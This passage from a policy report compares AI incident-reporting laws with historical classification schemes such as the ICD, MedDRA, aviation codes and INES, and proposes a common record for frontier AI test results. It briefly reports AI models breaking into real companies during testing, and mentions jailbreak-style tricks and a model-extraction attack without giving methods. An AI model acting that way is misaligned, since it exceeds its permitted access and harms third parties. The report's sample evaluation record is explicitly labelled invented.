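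There is little evidence on how consistently people apply these schemes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth et al., 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and two taxonomies that analysts had applied to them. It found that some kinds of incident are inherently ambiguous, and that editors can't avoid uncertainty about causes, severity and the extent of harm. The review shows where editors have to use discretion, but it does not measure how often they disagree.

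Most harms in the databases also differ from those that developers prepare for. The entries include a pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car and people wrongly arrested after face recognition errors. Neither kind of case would reach a threshold in a frontier lab's framework or count as a critical safety incident under California's law, which covers only the largest general-purpose models.

That gap doesn't prove that the labs worry about the wrong things, because a register of past harm can't show how likely a first biological attack is, and waiting for one to be recorded would be too late. News coverage is also a poor sample, since journalists are more likely to notice a fatal crash than a thousand unfair loan decisions. But anyone who relies on only one source will miss a lot, since the labs' lists omit most of the harm on record and the databases omit the dangers that the state laws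 address. The test break-ins are an unusual case of recorded harm that the laws also address.

### Two voluntary agreements

Governments have also sought promises from AI companies. President Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. As Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January. These commitments set procedures but don't specify which harms an auditor should look for. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, so the accord's title doesn't identify a class of dangerous models either.

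Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reported that the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Without such limits, one signatory could send an alert about a break-in like Anthropic's while another treated the same event as a routine testing failure.

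### Why the laws differ

Some differences come from what each legislature is allowed to do. The EU can write rules for a whole market and already has laws on fundamental rights to build on. The three American states have to leave room for the federal government, and all of them exempt its lawful activities from their definition of catastrophic risk. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House order that threatened states with lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding over their AI laws.

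Bargaining over the bill explains more of the detail. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the casualty figure at 100, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final figure of 50 covers more cases, but the committee also recorded amendments that narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". That narrowing mattered far more for the 2026 break-ins than the lower casualty figure did.

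New York's bill lost a similar provision. In the version that legislators first passed, a reportable "safety incident" included one that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Willkie (2025). A model that breaks into real companies while being tested might well have met that description. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. In the compromise, legislators kept the "reasonable belief" standard and the 72-hour deadline, which is shorter than California's, but accepted California's definitions, which cover fewer events.

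Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 7 July, two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. All three legislatures therefore settled their definitions before they could learn from these cases.

### What pulls them together

The state laws are similar mainly because legislators copied from earlier ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that Illinois borrowed many core obligations from earlier state laws. Reports are easier to compare as a result, since all three states ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description. Their reporting systems must also record whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Illinois added a requirement of its own, an annual independent audit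 from 2028.

Companies may reduce the remaining differences themselves. An early report satisfies every regulator, so a developer that must tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours has little reason to keep a slower procedure for California, and the strictest deadline will probably become the normal one. Companies are less likely to remove differences in definitions. A developer could send California every incident that the Code covers, since the law encourages some voluntary reports, but it may not want to volunteer bad news. The European Commission has meanwhile published its own template for incidents involving general-purpose models (MLex, 2025).

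A federal rule could go further. California and New York may let companies comply by following federal reporting rules that are at least as strict, and Illinois has a similar provision but also requires equivalent audits. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that the Trump administration wants comprehensive federal legislation instead of a patchwork of state laws.

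Laws that copied California's wording also copied its gaps, and the state is now under pressure to fill them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI has asked for a tougher law. In September, legislators from California, New York and Illinois jointly called for an industry safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

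Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules the same month, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards. If California widens its definition of an incident, it will no longer count the same events as New York and Illinois unless they amend their laws to match.

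## Classifications that lasted: disease, drug reactions, aviation and nuclear events

Nineteenth-century statisticians struggled to compare causes of death between countries because doctors and officials described them in different ways. They partly solved this problem with a list presented in 1893, which grew into the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Drug regulators, aviation investigators and nuclear authorities have also used shared schemes for decades.

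### A failed list and its successor

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) was the second attempt at a shared list of causes of death. *History of the Statistical Classification of Diseases and Causes of Death* (Moriyama, Loy and Robb-Smith, 2011) traces the first to a congress of statisticians in Brussels in 1853. The congress asked William Farr, who compiled England's death statistics, and Marc d'Espine of Geneva to draft one list for all countries. Farr and d'Espine couldn't agree on how to group diseases, so the next congress adopted a compromise list of 139 items. Statisticians revised it five times, but at the end of the 1880s most countries and cities that published cause-of-death figures still used their own lists.

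Jacques Bertillon, head of statistics for the city of Paris, presented the list that succeeded, which he had already tried there. It came in three versions, with 44, 99 and 161 conditions. The shorter versions summarised the longer ones, so a town using the shortest could still compare its figures with a city using the longest. Bertillon grouped most diseases by the part of the body they affect, because groupings based on the nature of disease tended to go out of date. He also wrote a dictionary for clerks that listed where each diagnosis belonged.

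By 1909, countries with a combined population of more than 212 million were using the list, though no treaty required it. Many European countries were reluctant to adopt it. Bertillon remarked that they wanted to be "above all comparable with themselves", since a new list would interrupt their statistics.

The World Health Organization (WHO) took over the ICD in 1948 and made it binding on members. Under the current regulations, which WHO (1967) adopted, members must use the latest revision, publish causes of death every year and have doctors record an underlying cause. They need to follow WHO's coding recommendations only "as far as possible", and they have six months to reject a revision or enter a reservation. One government explained in a reservation to the earlier regulations that it couldn't afford to change its nomenclature that year (Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, 1967).

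The regulations set no penalty, and many members don't comply with them. A WHO data expert quoted in EMJ's *79th World Health Assembly* said that only 73 of 194 member states could regularly produce data on deaths.

Where the system for recording causes of death works, it depends heavily on burial law. In the United States, a funeral director must file a death certificate, which includes the cause of death, to get a burial permit. Moriyama and colleagues describe the resulting statistics as mainly by-products of a legal process, so collecting them doesn't rely on people's interest in classification.

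The United States may soon show how much the treaty matters. NCVHS (2021), which advises the US government on health statistics, described reporting causes of death as a condition of WHO membership. The US has since left the WHO, according to the San Antonio Observer's *US Completes Withdrawal from World Health Organization*. If it keeps coding deaths with the ICD, habit and domestic law probably matter more than the treaty.

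### Choosing one cause of death

Most death statistics allow only one cause per death, but the biostatistician Raymond Pearl showed that several can qualify. In his example, a woman with breast cancer has an operation, develops pneumonia and dies. The cancer, the operation and the pneumonia could each count as the cause.

Since 1948 the ICD's answer has been the underlying cause, the condition that started the sequence. Coders find it like this:

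1. The doctor writes the immediate cause, pneumonia, on the top line of the certificate.
2. On the lines below, the doctor works backwards to the operation and then the cancer.
3. Other conditions that contributed to the death go in a separate part.
4. The coder normally takes the lowest line of the sequence, in this case breast cancer. Further rules apply if the sequence is medically implausible or if the ICD has a more informative category.

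Farr had given the reason for this choice a century earlier: to prevent deaths, people need to know which cause led to the others. MITRE's instruction to label the root cause of a software flaw follows similar logic.

Before the rules for choosing the main cause of death became binding, countries often chose different causes for the same death. In a test requested in 1929, the US Census Bureau sent 1,032 death certificates to other countries' statistical offices, and 18 countries took part. On average they agreed on the main cause in 57.5 per cent of cases, and agreement between individual countries ranged from about 32 to 90 per cent. These figures overstate everyday disagreement because the bureau chose difficult certificates, each with two to five conditions.

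Even with common rules, six countries that coded the same 1,000 death certificates in a later European study disagreed considerably, largely because coders had apparently ignored the ICD's instructions. In another study, doctors in six countries filled out certificates for the same case histories. Their certificates varied more than the coding did, so better coding rules could have removed only the smaller part of the variation.

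The United States gave up some consistency to join the common system. In a trial, coders agreed more when they applied the older American rules only to the doctor's sequence of causes than when they used the proposed international rules. Officials adopted the international rules anyway, partly because they could hardly urge doctors to fill in certificates carefully and then disregard the underlying cause the doctors identified.

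Since 1968 the United States has used software to apply the rules, and several other countries have adopted it. The software can process more than 99 per cent of records without a human coder. It codes identical entries the same way, but it can't verify that the doctor's entries are correct.

### Revisions, national versions and compromises

A new revision of a disease classification can make a disease suddenly seem more or less common. To measure this effect, statisticians code the same year's deaths under both the old and new versions. If the old version gives 1,000 deaths from a disease and the new one gives 1,100, the "comparability ratio" is 1.1, and multiplying earlier totals by 1.1 makes them roughly comparable with later ones. Other changes can also break a trend. When the United States added a line to its death certificate in 1989, recorded deaths from diabetes rose abruptly.

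The ICD grew from 179 categories in 1900 to about 8,000 in 1999, largely because hospitals and insurers began using it for medical records and payments. Hospitals and insurers want detailed, up-to-date terms, while people who study deaths want broad categories that seldom change. National versions were one way to satisfy both. WHO authorised countries to adapt the ninth and tenth revisions to their own needs (NCVHS, 2023).

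But the two groups of users can end up using different revisions. The United States began coding deaths with the tenth revision in January 1999 and didn't use it for clinical records until October 2015, nearly 17 years later, according to Dx Revision Watch's *World Health Assembly adopts ICD-11*.

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who studied how people build and use information systems, thought such compromises help keep a classification in use. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), they described "boundary objects", which different groups can use in their own ways while recognising them as the same thing. For example, an insurer and an epidemiologist can both use the ICD without agreeing on what a disease is.

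Bowker and Star also stressed that compromises favour some people over others, and the history of the ICD offers examples. Farr left out separate headings for diseases that were rare in England. The fourth revision moved diseases that caused deaths in only a few countries into footnotes, and the eighth listed the accident hazards most common in the West. A health ministry elsewhere could apply the classification correctly and still get little detail about the causes of death in its population.

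The eleventh revision, ICD-11, took effect in January 2022, but adoption has been slow. WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) counts 132 countries "at various stages of implementation", which could range from early planning to daily use. WHO's online service processed 70,000 death certificates in three months, less than half of one per cent of the roughly 15 million deaths that occur worldwide in that time. But countries can also use the classification offline.

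WHO has little power to hurry countries into adopting the eleventh revision. According to WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation*, they may use the tenth for as long as necessary, although WHO stopped maintaining it in 2018. WHO publishes mapping tables between the two revisions but warns against using them to convert data automatically. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, expects each country to move according to its own priorities and capacities.

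Payments are a major obstacle to adopting ICD-11. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *ICD-11* (2026) reported on 2 December that Germany still has no date for official use. The government must first assess the effects on payments to doctors and hospitals and on transfers between health insurers. The United States was still exploring the change in 2025, according to RACmonitor's *ICD-11 in 2025*, which also cited the complexity of US payment systems. Linking a classification to payments makes it hard to revise as well as to abandon.

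### Drug reactions: a dictionary paid for by its users

Patients describe side effects in countless ways, and drug companies have to report many of them to regulators. MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, arranges these descriptions on five levels:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Lowest level term | Feeling queasy |
| Preferred term | Nausea |
| High level term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms |
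| High level group term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms |
| System organ class | Gastrointestinal disorders |

MedDRA has more than 80,000 terms at its lowest level, so a coder can usually find something close to the patient's own words. Analysts can then count cases at a higher level. A preferred term can belong to several of the 27 top-level classes. Influenza, for example, is both an infection and a respiratory disorder. MedDRA makes one class primary for each term, so analysts can add up the classes without counting a case twice.

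Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States developed the dictionary together in the 1990s. European and Japanese regulators require it in safety reports, and the US Food and Drug Administration uses it in its database. New versions come out every March and September, and the upper levels change only in March. The maintainers mark outdated lowest level terms as "non-current" instead of deleting them, which keeps old reports readable.

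Companies pay for MedDRA through a subscription based on their revenue, while regulators use it for free. This income is probably more secure than CVE's, because a company that sells medicines in Europe can't easily do without MedDRA. CVE's funding comes mainly from one government. The subscription arrangement might not work for a scheme that nobody has to use.

Because the terms are so detailed, signs of liver damage may be scattered across many of them, such as "jaundice" and "hepatitis", and an analyst who searches for only one will miss cases. The maintainers therefore publish groups of terms for common safety questions.

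Coding can also hide a danger. In a 1990s trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, the manufacturer used an older dictionary and filed suicidal thoughts and behaviour under "emotional lability". In *Restoring Study 329* (2015), Le Noury and colleagues recoded the trial's records with MedDRA and found more suicidal behaviour than the original publication had reported. A more precise dictionary makes a mild term easier to challenge, but it can't stop a company from choosing one.

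### Aviation: one accident, several codes

Suppose an aircraft's engine fails, the pilots lose control and the aircraft crashes. Under an ICD-style rule, investigators would record only the engine failure. Aviation's classification lets them record both "system/component failure (powerplant)" and "loss of control in flight". A single label would hide either the fault in the engine or a possible weakness in pilot training.

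These labels come from a team set up by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership between the US government and industry. Airlines, manufacturers, pilots' associations, regulators and accident investigators had kept records under different definitions, so the records were hard to pool. Experts from these groups wrote more than 30 common categories, with notes on where one ends and another begins. For example, a crash into a mountain counts as "controlled flight into terrain" if the crew was in control of the aircraft, but as "loss of control" if it followed a stall.

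Agreement was probably easier because the categories describe what happened rather than who was at fault. Under ICAO's rules, accident investigations are meant only to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Participants also benefit from one another's records, since a defect that brings down one airline's aircraft may exist in another's.

When accidents can have several codes each, the category totals add up to more than the number of accidents, which makes them harder to interpret. Boeing's annual summary of jet accidents therefore lists each accident under one principal category. Someone still has to choose that category, but the full record keeps the other codes.

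### The nuclear scale and Fukushima

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates the severity of events from 0 to 7. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster, to help authorities explain the seriousness of an event to the public. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The country where the event happened, not the IAEA, rates it on three criteria: harm to people and the environment, the state of the barriers that contain radiation, and the loss of other safety measures. The highest of the three ratings becomes the event's level.

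After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan's regulator changed its rating twice in a month:

| Date | Level |
|---|---|
| 12 March 2011 | 4 |
| 18 March 2011 | 5 |
| 12 April 2011 | 7 |

France's nuclear safety authority had said within days of the Fukushima accident that level 4 was too low. New estimates of the radioactive release explain much of the later increase in the rating, but Japan's regulator also changed how it counted. In March it had rated the damaged reactors separately, and in April it treated three of them as a single event. CVE's managers similarly have to decide whether to count software flaws found together as one flaw or several.

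Fukushima's first rating was too low to convey the danger. The final rating, level 7, drew a different objection because it matched Chernobyl's. Japanese agencies estimated that Fukushima released 370,000 to 630,000 terabecquerels of radioactivity, compared with about 5.2 million at Chernobyl. Chernobyl's release was roughly 8 to 14 times larger, or about one full step on the scale, but the scale has no level 8, so it couldn't distinguish between the two worst accidents in the history of nuclear power.

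In 2013 the regulator rated a leak of contaminated water at the same site as level 1, then raised it to level 3. The IAEA suggested that the regulator explain why it was rating this leak when it hadn't rated similar ones. People using the same manual can therefore disagree about whether to rate an event at all, and at what level.

### Testing the pattern

The four schemes compare as follows:

| | ICD | MedDRA | CAST/ICAO categories | INES |
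|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian | WHO | An international body of regulators and industry | Joint team of ICAO and CAST | IAEA, with the OECD's nuclear agency |
| Funding | WHO's budget; free to users | Company subscriptions | Mainly the participating organisations | The two agencies and national authorities |
| Mandate | Treaty-based duty, no penalty | Drug regulation in major markets | Duty to report accidents, but no treaty on the categories | Voluntary |
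| Revision | About every ten years at first, later less often, with updates in between | Twice a year | As needed | Occasional new manuals |
| Coding rules | Detailed rules for choosing the underlying cause | Guidance on choosing terms | Notes for each category | Manual with criteria and examples |
| Several codes for one item? | One underlying cause; other conditions can also get codes | Yes, and a term can belong to several classes | Yes | No, the highest rating counts |

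All four classifications have a custodian, written rules and a way to make revisions. Schemes that fell out of use had these too, so a custodian and regular revisions may help a scheme survive but don't guarantee it. An international congress backed the list of 1855, which went through five revisions. The American Medical Association took charge of the *Standard Nomenclature of Diseases and Operations*, which hospitals used to index patients' records, and revised it until 1961 before abandoning it.

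The nomenclature lost out to the ICD, which was simpler. Moriyama and colleagues describe a trial in which hospital staff used both to find records. The ICD took less time, gave more consistent codes and found more of the relevant records, though it also brought up more irrelevant ones. The same association's list of medical procedures, first published in 1966, is still in use, and American doctors need its codes to bill insurers. The contrast suggests that a link to payment helps a scheme last, but this is only one comparison.

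Mandates don't explain why some classifications lasted and others failed either. Bertillon's list of causes of death spread for half a century before any treaty required it, the INES scale for nuclear events is voluntary, and most WHO members don't regularly produce the death statistics they have promised.

A better candidate explanation is that each scheme takes its labels from a task people would have to do anyway. Families need to bury the dead, companies need permission to sell medicines, investigators need to write accident reports, and governments need to tell the public about a nuclear accident. There are counterexamples, though. Hospitals had to index their records whichever scheme they used, and the old nomenclature still fell out of use. From the sixteenth century, London parish clerks compiled weekly lists of burials and causes of death, but many eventually reported irregularly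 or not at all.

The pattern is also subject to survivorship bias, because these four schemes were chosen for having lasted. A fair test would take every scheme launched in a field over some period, including the forgotten ones, and record each one's features before checking whether it survived. Until someone does this, the cases support at most the claim that a scheme is more likely to last when it serves an existing routine, no rival does the job better, and old records stay usable after a revision.

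A classification can also last without being applied consistently. When the ICD was more than 30 years old, statistical offices still agreed on little more than half of the difficult death certificates. People kept using it because an imperfect common list was more useful than a separate list for each country.

### How far AI resembles disease and aircraft

Human bodies hardly change between revisions of the ICD, and airliners stay in service for decades. But AI developers release new models every few months, and Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research twice since February 2026. WHO can act quickly when a new disease appears. The ICD's tenth revision left codes beginning with U free for such cases, and WHO assigned one to Covid-19 in early 2020. However, the ICD already covered viral infections, whereas a new AI ability may require a category that nobody had thought of.

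Doctors and aviation investigators also have large numbers of past cases to sort. The catastrophes that AI labs' thresholds are meant to prevent haven't happened, so nobody can check the categories against them. INES is a closer parallel for AI because severe nuclear accidents are rare. Only two have reached level 7, and they were enough to show that the top of the scale was too coarse.

Incentives also differ, though less than they appear to. Hardly anyone profits when a doctor mistakes one fatal disease for another, but a hospital can earn more by recording a costlier diagnosis, and the paroxetine trial shows what a drug company may gain from describing a reaction in mild terms. An AI lab that puts its own model above a threshold has to pay for the extra safeguards. Under INES, a national authority makes the final decision on the rating, not the reactor's operator.

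## What a common scheme for frontier AI would need from labs and regulators

Labs and regulators could share a scheme without agreeing on how dangerous a model is, much as insurers and epidemiologists share the ICD. They would need a common way to record what a test found, and each could then apply its own threshold to the same record. Six features would help, each a response to something that went wrong elsewhere:

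| Feature | What went wrong without it | What labs would do | What regulators would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers kept apart from categories | One software flaw had ten names | Number every flaw and test result before classifying it | Accept the same number in every filing |
| Several attributes instead of one tree | The xterm flaw fitted five classes | Record who acts, by what route, with which ability and with what harm | Ask for the same fields |
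| Thresholds kept apart from categories | Moderators who label a post also decide its fate | Publish the result separately from the risk level | Set legal thresholds outside the shared scheme |
| Coding rules with published agreement | CVSS raters changed 43 per cent of their ratings on a second try | Let outsiders recode a sample | Publish the agreement figures |
| Versions with mappings | CWE-269 fell in a ranking after a change in counting | Publish a mapping with each revision | Cite a version, with a date for moving to the next |
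| A custodian with more than one funder | The CVE contract nearly lapsed | Pay dues without getting a veto | Share the cost with other governments |

The evidence for these features is uneven. Identifiers have the best record, since CVE numbers have stayed in use through 27 years of argument about categories and scores. Measured agreement seems less important for survival, because the ICD lasted even though statistical offices disagreed on more than 40 per cent of difficult death certificates. But labs have more reason to check agreement than those offices did, because assigning the wrong level to an AI model can change its safeguards, not just a statistic.

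### Numbering flaws and test results

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by a US non-profit, already assigns identifiers to flaws in AI systems. It began slowly. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 public vulnerability entries from 2022 and 2023. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar describes a rebuild that added 277 reports. One of them, AVID-2026-R0010, concerns a flaw in DB-GPT, an AI tool for working with databases.

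AVID now files every new submission as a "report" rather than a "vulnerability", because people in the field haven't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. Its own classification is now one of several in a library, so a security team can sort the reports by CVSS score and a policy team by legal category. Mann and Christey made a similar choice for CVE in 1999, when they prioritized listing flaws over classifying them. Some of the new reports cover flaws that already have CVE numbers, which does no harm if each report gives both identifiers.

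The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that some problems don't belong on the CVE list. A model's tendency to memorise its training data, for instance, is a statistical behaviour that developers have to deal with when they design applications. That is a reason to list such problems elsewhere, but people still need a way to refer to them.

Deciding what counts as one flaw will be harder for frontier AI than it was for software. CVE counts flaws separately if a programmer could fix each one independently, but retraining a model may fix several problems at once, or make one rarer without removing it. A trick that gets five companies' models to ignore their rules could count as one flaw or five.

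Anyone who discovers such a trick also has to work out whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Their forms had 7 to 53 fields and used incompatible taxonomies. The researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

The FLARE-AI reporting system starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Only six fields are compulsory. The software then produces a machine-readable file and can send it to the developers, databases and response centres the reporter selects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) outlines a similar idea in which organisations subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, could receive every report tagged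 "Llama 3.3".

Even FLARE-AI's first question, about real-world harm, needs a coding rule. The paper's sample report describes an attack that extracted part of an OpenAI model through its public interface. The report marks real-world harm as "true", but it also lists "testing" as how the flaw was discovered. One rater might count the loss of trade secrets as harm, while another might decide that a successful test hurt nobody.

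Test results need ID numbers too, because the same model can get different scores on the same test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites the language model LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 with one piece of testing software and 48.8 with another on MMLU, a broad exam for AI models. The paper's public database gives every run its own ID number and keeps both results. Nobody can overwrite an accepted record, so maintainers publish corrections separately.

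By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 31 reporting formats. Averaged across the formats, only 27 per cent of published results named the platform that ran the model, and only 23 per cent gave the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.

### Describing a danger with several attributes

Suppose a criminal steals a model and uses it to design a virus. In a single tree of categories, this could go under theft, misuse or biology. Separate fields let a rater record all three, and they need fewer labels. Four fields with five values each can describe 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations with 20 labels. The AIR 2024 list of AI risks included 60 categories that combined three kinds of discriminatory activity with 20 protected characteristics. Two fields with 23 labels in total would have covered the same combinations.

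Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six catastrophic risks using seven attributes:

| Attribute | Question | Chin's answer for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone mean to cause harm? | Intentional |
| Competency | Does the harm come from the model's ability or its failure? | Competent |
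| Entity | Do people, AI or both cause it? | Humans |
| Polarity | Does it involve one agent or several? | Single-agent |
| Linearity | Do the causes form a simple chain or a more complex system? | Linear |
| Reach | Does the harm spread beyond those directly involved? | Internalised |
| Order | Is it a direct effect or a knock-on effect? | First-order |

"Internalised" is an odd answer on reach, because Chin defines internalised harm as falling mainly on people directly involved in the activity, and a released pathogen would mostly kill bystanders. A second coder might well choose "externalised". Coders can therefore still disagree after a category is split into attributes, but this disagreement affects only one field and leaves the other six usable.

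Software can compare such descriptions only if everyone uses the same terms. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, from October 2026, presents two machine-readable vocabularies. AIRO defines the links between an AI system, its purpose, its users and its risks, and VAIR lists terms for describing each of them. Their developers updated both through seven versions of the AI Act, then merged them into a larger vocabulary. A community group at W3C, the web standards body, maintains that vocabulary, so the terms no longer depend on one research team.

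Other people have used these vocabularies. Of the 63 studies that cited AIRO, 22 reused it, including work by IBM researchers, and 8 of the 58 that cited VAIR reused it. But only two studies had used AIRO through the merged vocabulary. The vocabularies also lack important terms that a frontier lab would need, because they cover AI systems built for a specific purpose, such as monitoring exams, and leave out general-purpose models.

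### A sample record

The record below combines attributes like Chin's with fields from Batzner's database and from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. **The model, the test and all the results are invented for illustration.**

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | EVAL-2026-00417, version 1 |
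| Model | Example-4, build of 3 November 2026, with refusals switched off |
| Tester | The developer |
| Test | 200 questions on rescuing failed virology experiments, version 2.1, open-ended answers |
| Settings | One attempt per question, no internet access, temperature 0.7 |
| Result | 62 per cent correct (95 per cent confidence interval: 55 to 69) |
| Comparison | Virologists averaged 40 per cent on the same questions |
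| Score that would rule out the ability, fixed in advance | Below 40 per cent |
| Outside check | Two experts regraded 50 answers together; kappa with the developer's grades 0.76 |
| Who acts | A person, deliberately |
| Route | Misuse through the developer's own service |
| Ability | Solving practical problems in virology |
| Possible harm | Death and illness among the public |
| Withheld | The questions; a national AI institute has seen them and confirms the description |
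| Linked decisions | Lab A, framework version 3: below threshold. Lab B, framework version 2: threshold reached, because the lab can't rule the ability out |

The two labs reach opposite decisions from the same result, and the record shows that they differ over the burden of proof. If Lab A later changes its threshold, it can add a new decision without altering the result, and outsiders can compare the new decision with the old one.

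In the outside check, the developer had marked 31 of the 50 answers correct and the experts 27, and they agreed on 44. Chance agreement is 0.62 × 0.54 + 0.38 × 0.46 = 0.51, which gives a kappa of 0.76. In five of the six disagreements, only the developer had marked the answer correct, so the true score may be closer to 54 per cent than 62. Both figures are well above 40 per cent, so the lower score would not rule out the ability.

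The record should include the answer format, because it can hide progress. OpenAI's o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59 per cent on a multiple-choice virology test that asked for one correct option. When the test's makers asked for every correct option, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025).

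### What labs would have to publish

A lab that has run a test should already have most of this information, so filling in the record would probably take little work. Mapping one framework to another takes more judgement. An accurate mapping would show that Google's critical level for biological weapons overlaps with both of Anthropic's levels but is not equivalent to either.

Letting outsiders recode results is the largest concession, but it has a precedent. Reed and colleagues checked the reports for three models from spring 2025 (o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) against STREAM. For most tests, two analysts judged independently, then settled their differences with a third. The team also sent its conclusions to the companies, which could object.

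For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met or partly met the criterion. No report met any of the other seven. For example, none gave a sample question or stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The reports came out before STREAM, so these results are a baseline rather than evidence that labs broke a standard they had accepted.

These analysts could judge only what the companies had published. To check whether a lab graded its model's answers fairly, outsiders would need to see the answers, as in the invented example. Labs could share a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, as long as someone else drew it.

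### What regulators would have to accept and pay for

A common record would save little work if every authority still required its own form. Longpre and colleagues describe FLARE-AI as a tool for coordination, not compliance, and it doesn't format reports for bodies such as the EU's AI Office. The EU, California, New York and Illinois could accept the same core record, ask for extra details where their laws differ, and keep their own deadlines and definitions of a reportable incident.

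Regulators should also cite a particular version of the scheme, so that the custodian can't change a company's legal duties by editing a definition. But a law that cites one version indefinitely could leave users on different revisions, as happened with the ICD in the United States. Setting a date to review the citation would limit both risks.

The scheme should cost less to maintain than CVE, because frontier labs produce far fewer test results than the software industry produces flaws. Expert recoding would probably be the main expense. Dues based on revenue, as with MedDRA, could cover part of it, but that income would be secure only if regulators required companies to use the scheme.

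Finally, outside researchers need legal protection, often called a "safe harbour", when they test models in good faith and report what they find. Longpre and colleagues consider this protection essential. Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems they studied allow anonymous reports, so many researchers have to identify themselves to a company whose terms they may have broken. The protection also needs limits, because merely possessing abuse images that a model has generated may be a crime. FLARE-AI therefore blocks reports of them and directs people to the proper authorities.

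### What is in use at the end of 2026

European standards can have legal weight. If the European Commission decides that a standard accurately reflects the AI Act, it can list the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

The first standard to support the EU AI Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date it takes legal effect. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published by CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies behind EN 18286, says the standard covers quality management for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring. It gives companies a framework for governance and documentation but no way to measure whether a model could help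 build a weapon.

A companion standard on risk management is not finished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was a draft in May, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition, was open for public comment until 11 November. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying technical standards for general-purpose models so that it can test the Code of Practice first.

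Other bodies supply parts of a scheme. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has joint standards on AI terminology and risk management, which AIRO and VAIR draw on. On 2 June, the OECD launched version 2.0 of the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, which companies can use to publish voluntary reports and update them every year. OECD (2026) says it aligned the framework with several risk management systems. The companies' reports describe their practices, so they complement a register of test results but can't replace one.

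National AI institutes, which have had an international network since 2024, may be the best placed to spread a common record. The UK's institute makes Inspect, a widely used program for testing models, and Batzner and colleagues have written software that converts Inspect's results into their format. If the institutes published their own results in that format, labs would have a working example to copy.

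Labs and regulators therefore have several usable parts of a common scheme, but no common record that they must use for frontier test results. Political support may also be weakening. Yoo (2026) finds in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* that policymakers in the United States, the EU, the UK and Australia are moving from standards centred on harm towards ones that promote productivity and innovation. Even a published standard may have little effect, and its effect can be hard to judge. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, the NIST report found that organisations often develop AI standards without a formal way to measure adoption.

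### Objections to a common scheme

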